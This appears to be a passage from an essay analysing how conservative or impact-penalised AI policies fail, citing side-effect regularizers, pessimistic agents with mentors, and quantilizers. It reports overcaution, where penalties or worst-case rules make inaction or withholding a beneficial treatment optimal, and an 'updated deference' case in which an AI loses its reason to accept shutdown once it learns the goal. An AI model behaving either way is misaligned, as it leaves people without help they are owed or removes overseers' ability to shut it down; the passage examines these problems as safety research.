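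Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive, but gives the agent a new one to undo its own useful work afterwards. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) instead reward the agent for keeping future tasks possible, and count only tasks that would have been possible under a default policy. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere.

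In real environments, small actions can have large and unpredictable effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that almost anything an agent does then changes the future, so a strong impact penalty makes inaction the best choice. A weaker penalty lets the agent act, but may penalise causing a hurricane no more than causing an ordinary change in the weather.

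Caution that depends on uncertainty also ends once the uncertainty is resolved. The LessWrong entry *updated deference* describes an AI that lets people shut it down because they know more about its goal than it does. The AI may do even better by learning the goal from them, and it then no longer has a reason to defer.

### Repairs and their limits

A defender of conservative policies can reply that these cases depend on a poor fallback, badly placed uncertainty or an incomplete measure of harm, and that developers can often correct all three. If only 2% of untreated patients died, withholding a treatment with an estimated death rate of 20% would be right on average as well as in the worst case. The gridworld failure also came from using only part of the worst-case method, which includes a safety test before deployment. Every policy the method produced failed that test, so a developer who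 followed the full procedure would have kept the existing policy and its return of 0.4.

Comparing new policies with a good baseline prevents a fall to zero, but it doesn't help the clinic that currently treats nobody. A mentor can help there if the mentor is a doctor who would give the treatment, because the agent can eventually do as well as the doctor by asking. Cohen and Hutter conclude from their theorem about matching the mentor that pessimism need not cripple an agent. But if the mentor also withholds the treatment, the theorem still holds and the patients are no better off.

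Uncertainty assigned to the wrong options is harder to correct, because the developer needs to know which uncertain options are dangerous. The developer can check this by collecting trusted ratings for a sample of unfamiliar options and comparing them with the estimates. If the options turn out worse than estimated, a penalty is useful. If their true returns are above the estimates as often as below them, the penalty mainly discourages the policy from trying anything new.

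Counting harm from omissions corrects a rule that minimises expected harm, as in the medical question, but it doesn't correct a worst-case rule. The calculation for the new treatment counted every death from withholding it, and the worst-case rule still led to withholding it.

A quantilizer's bound already covers harm from omissions, because it holds for every kind of harm. But a quantilizer can only choose among responses the trusted model might give, so if the trusted model always omits some piece of advice, the quantilizer will too.
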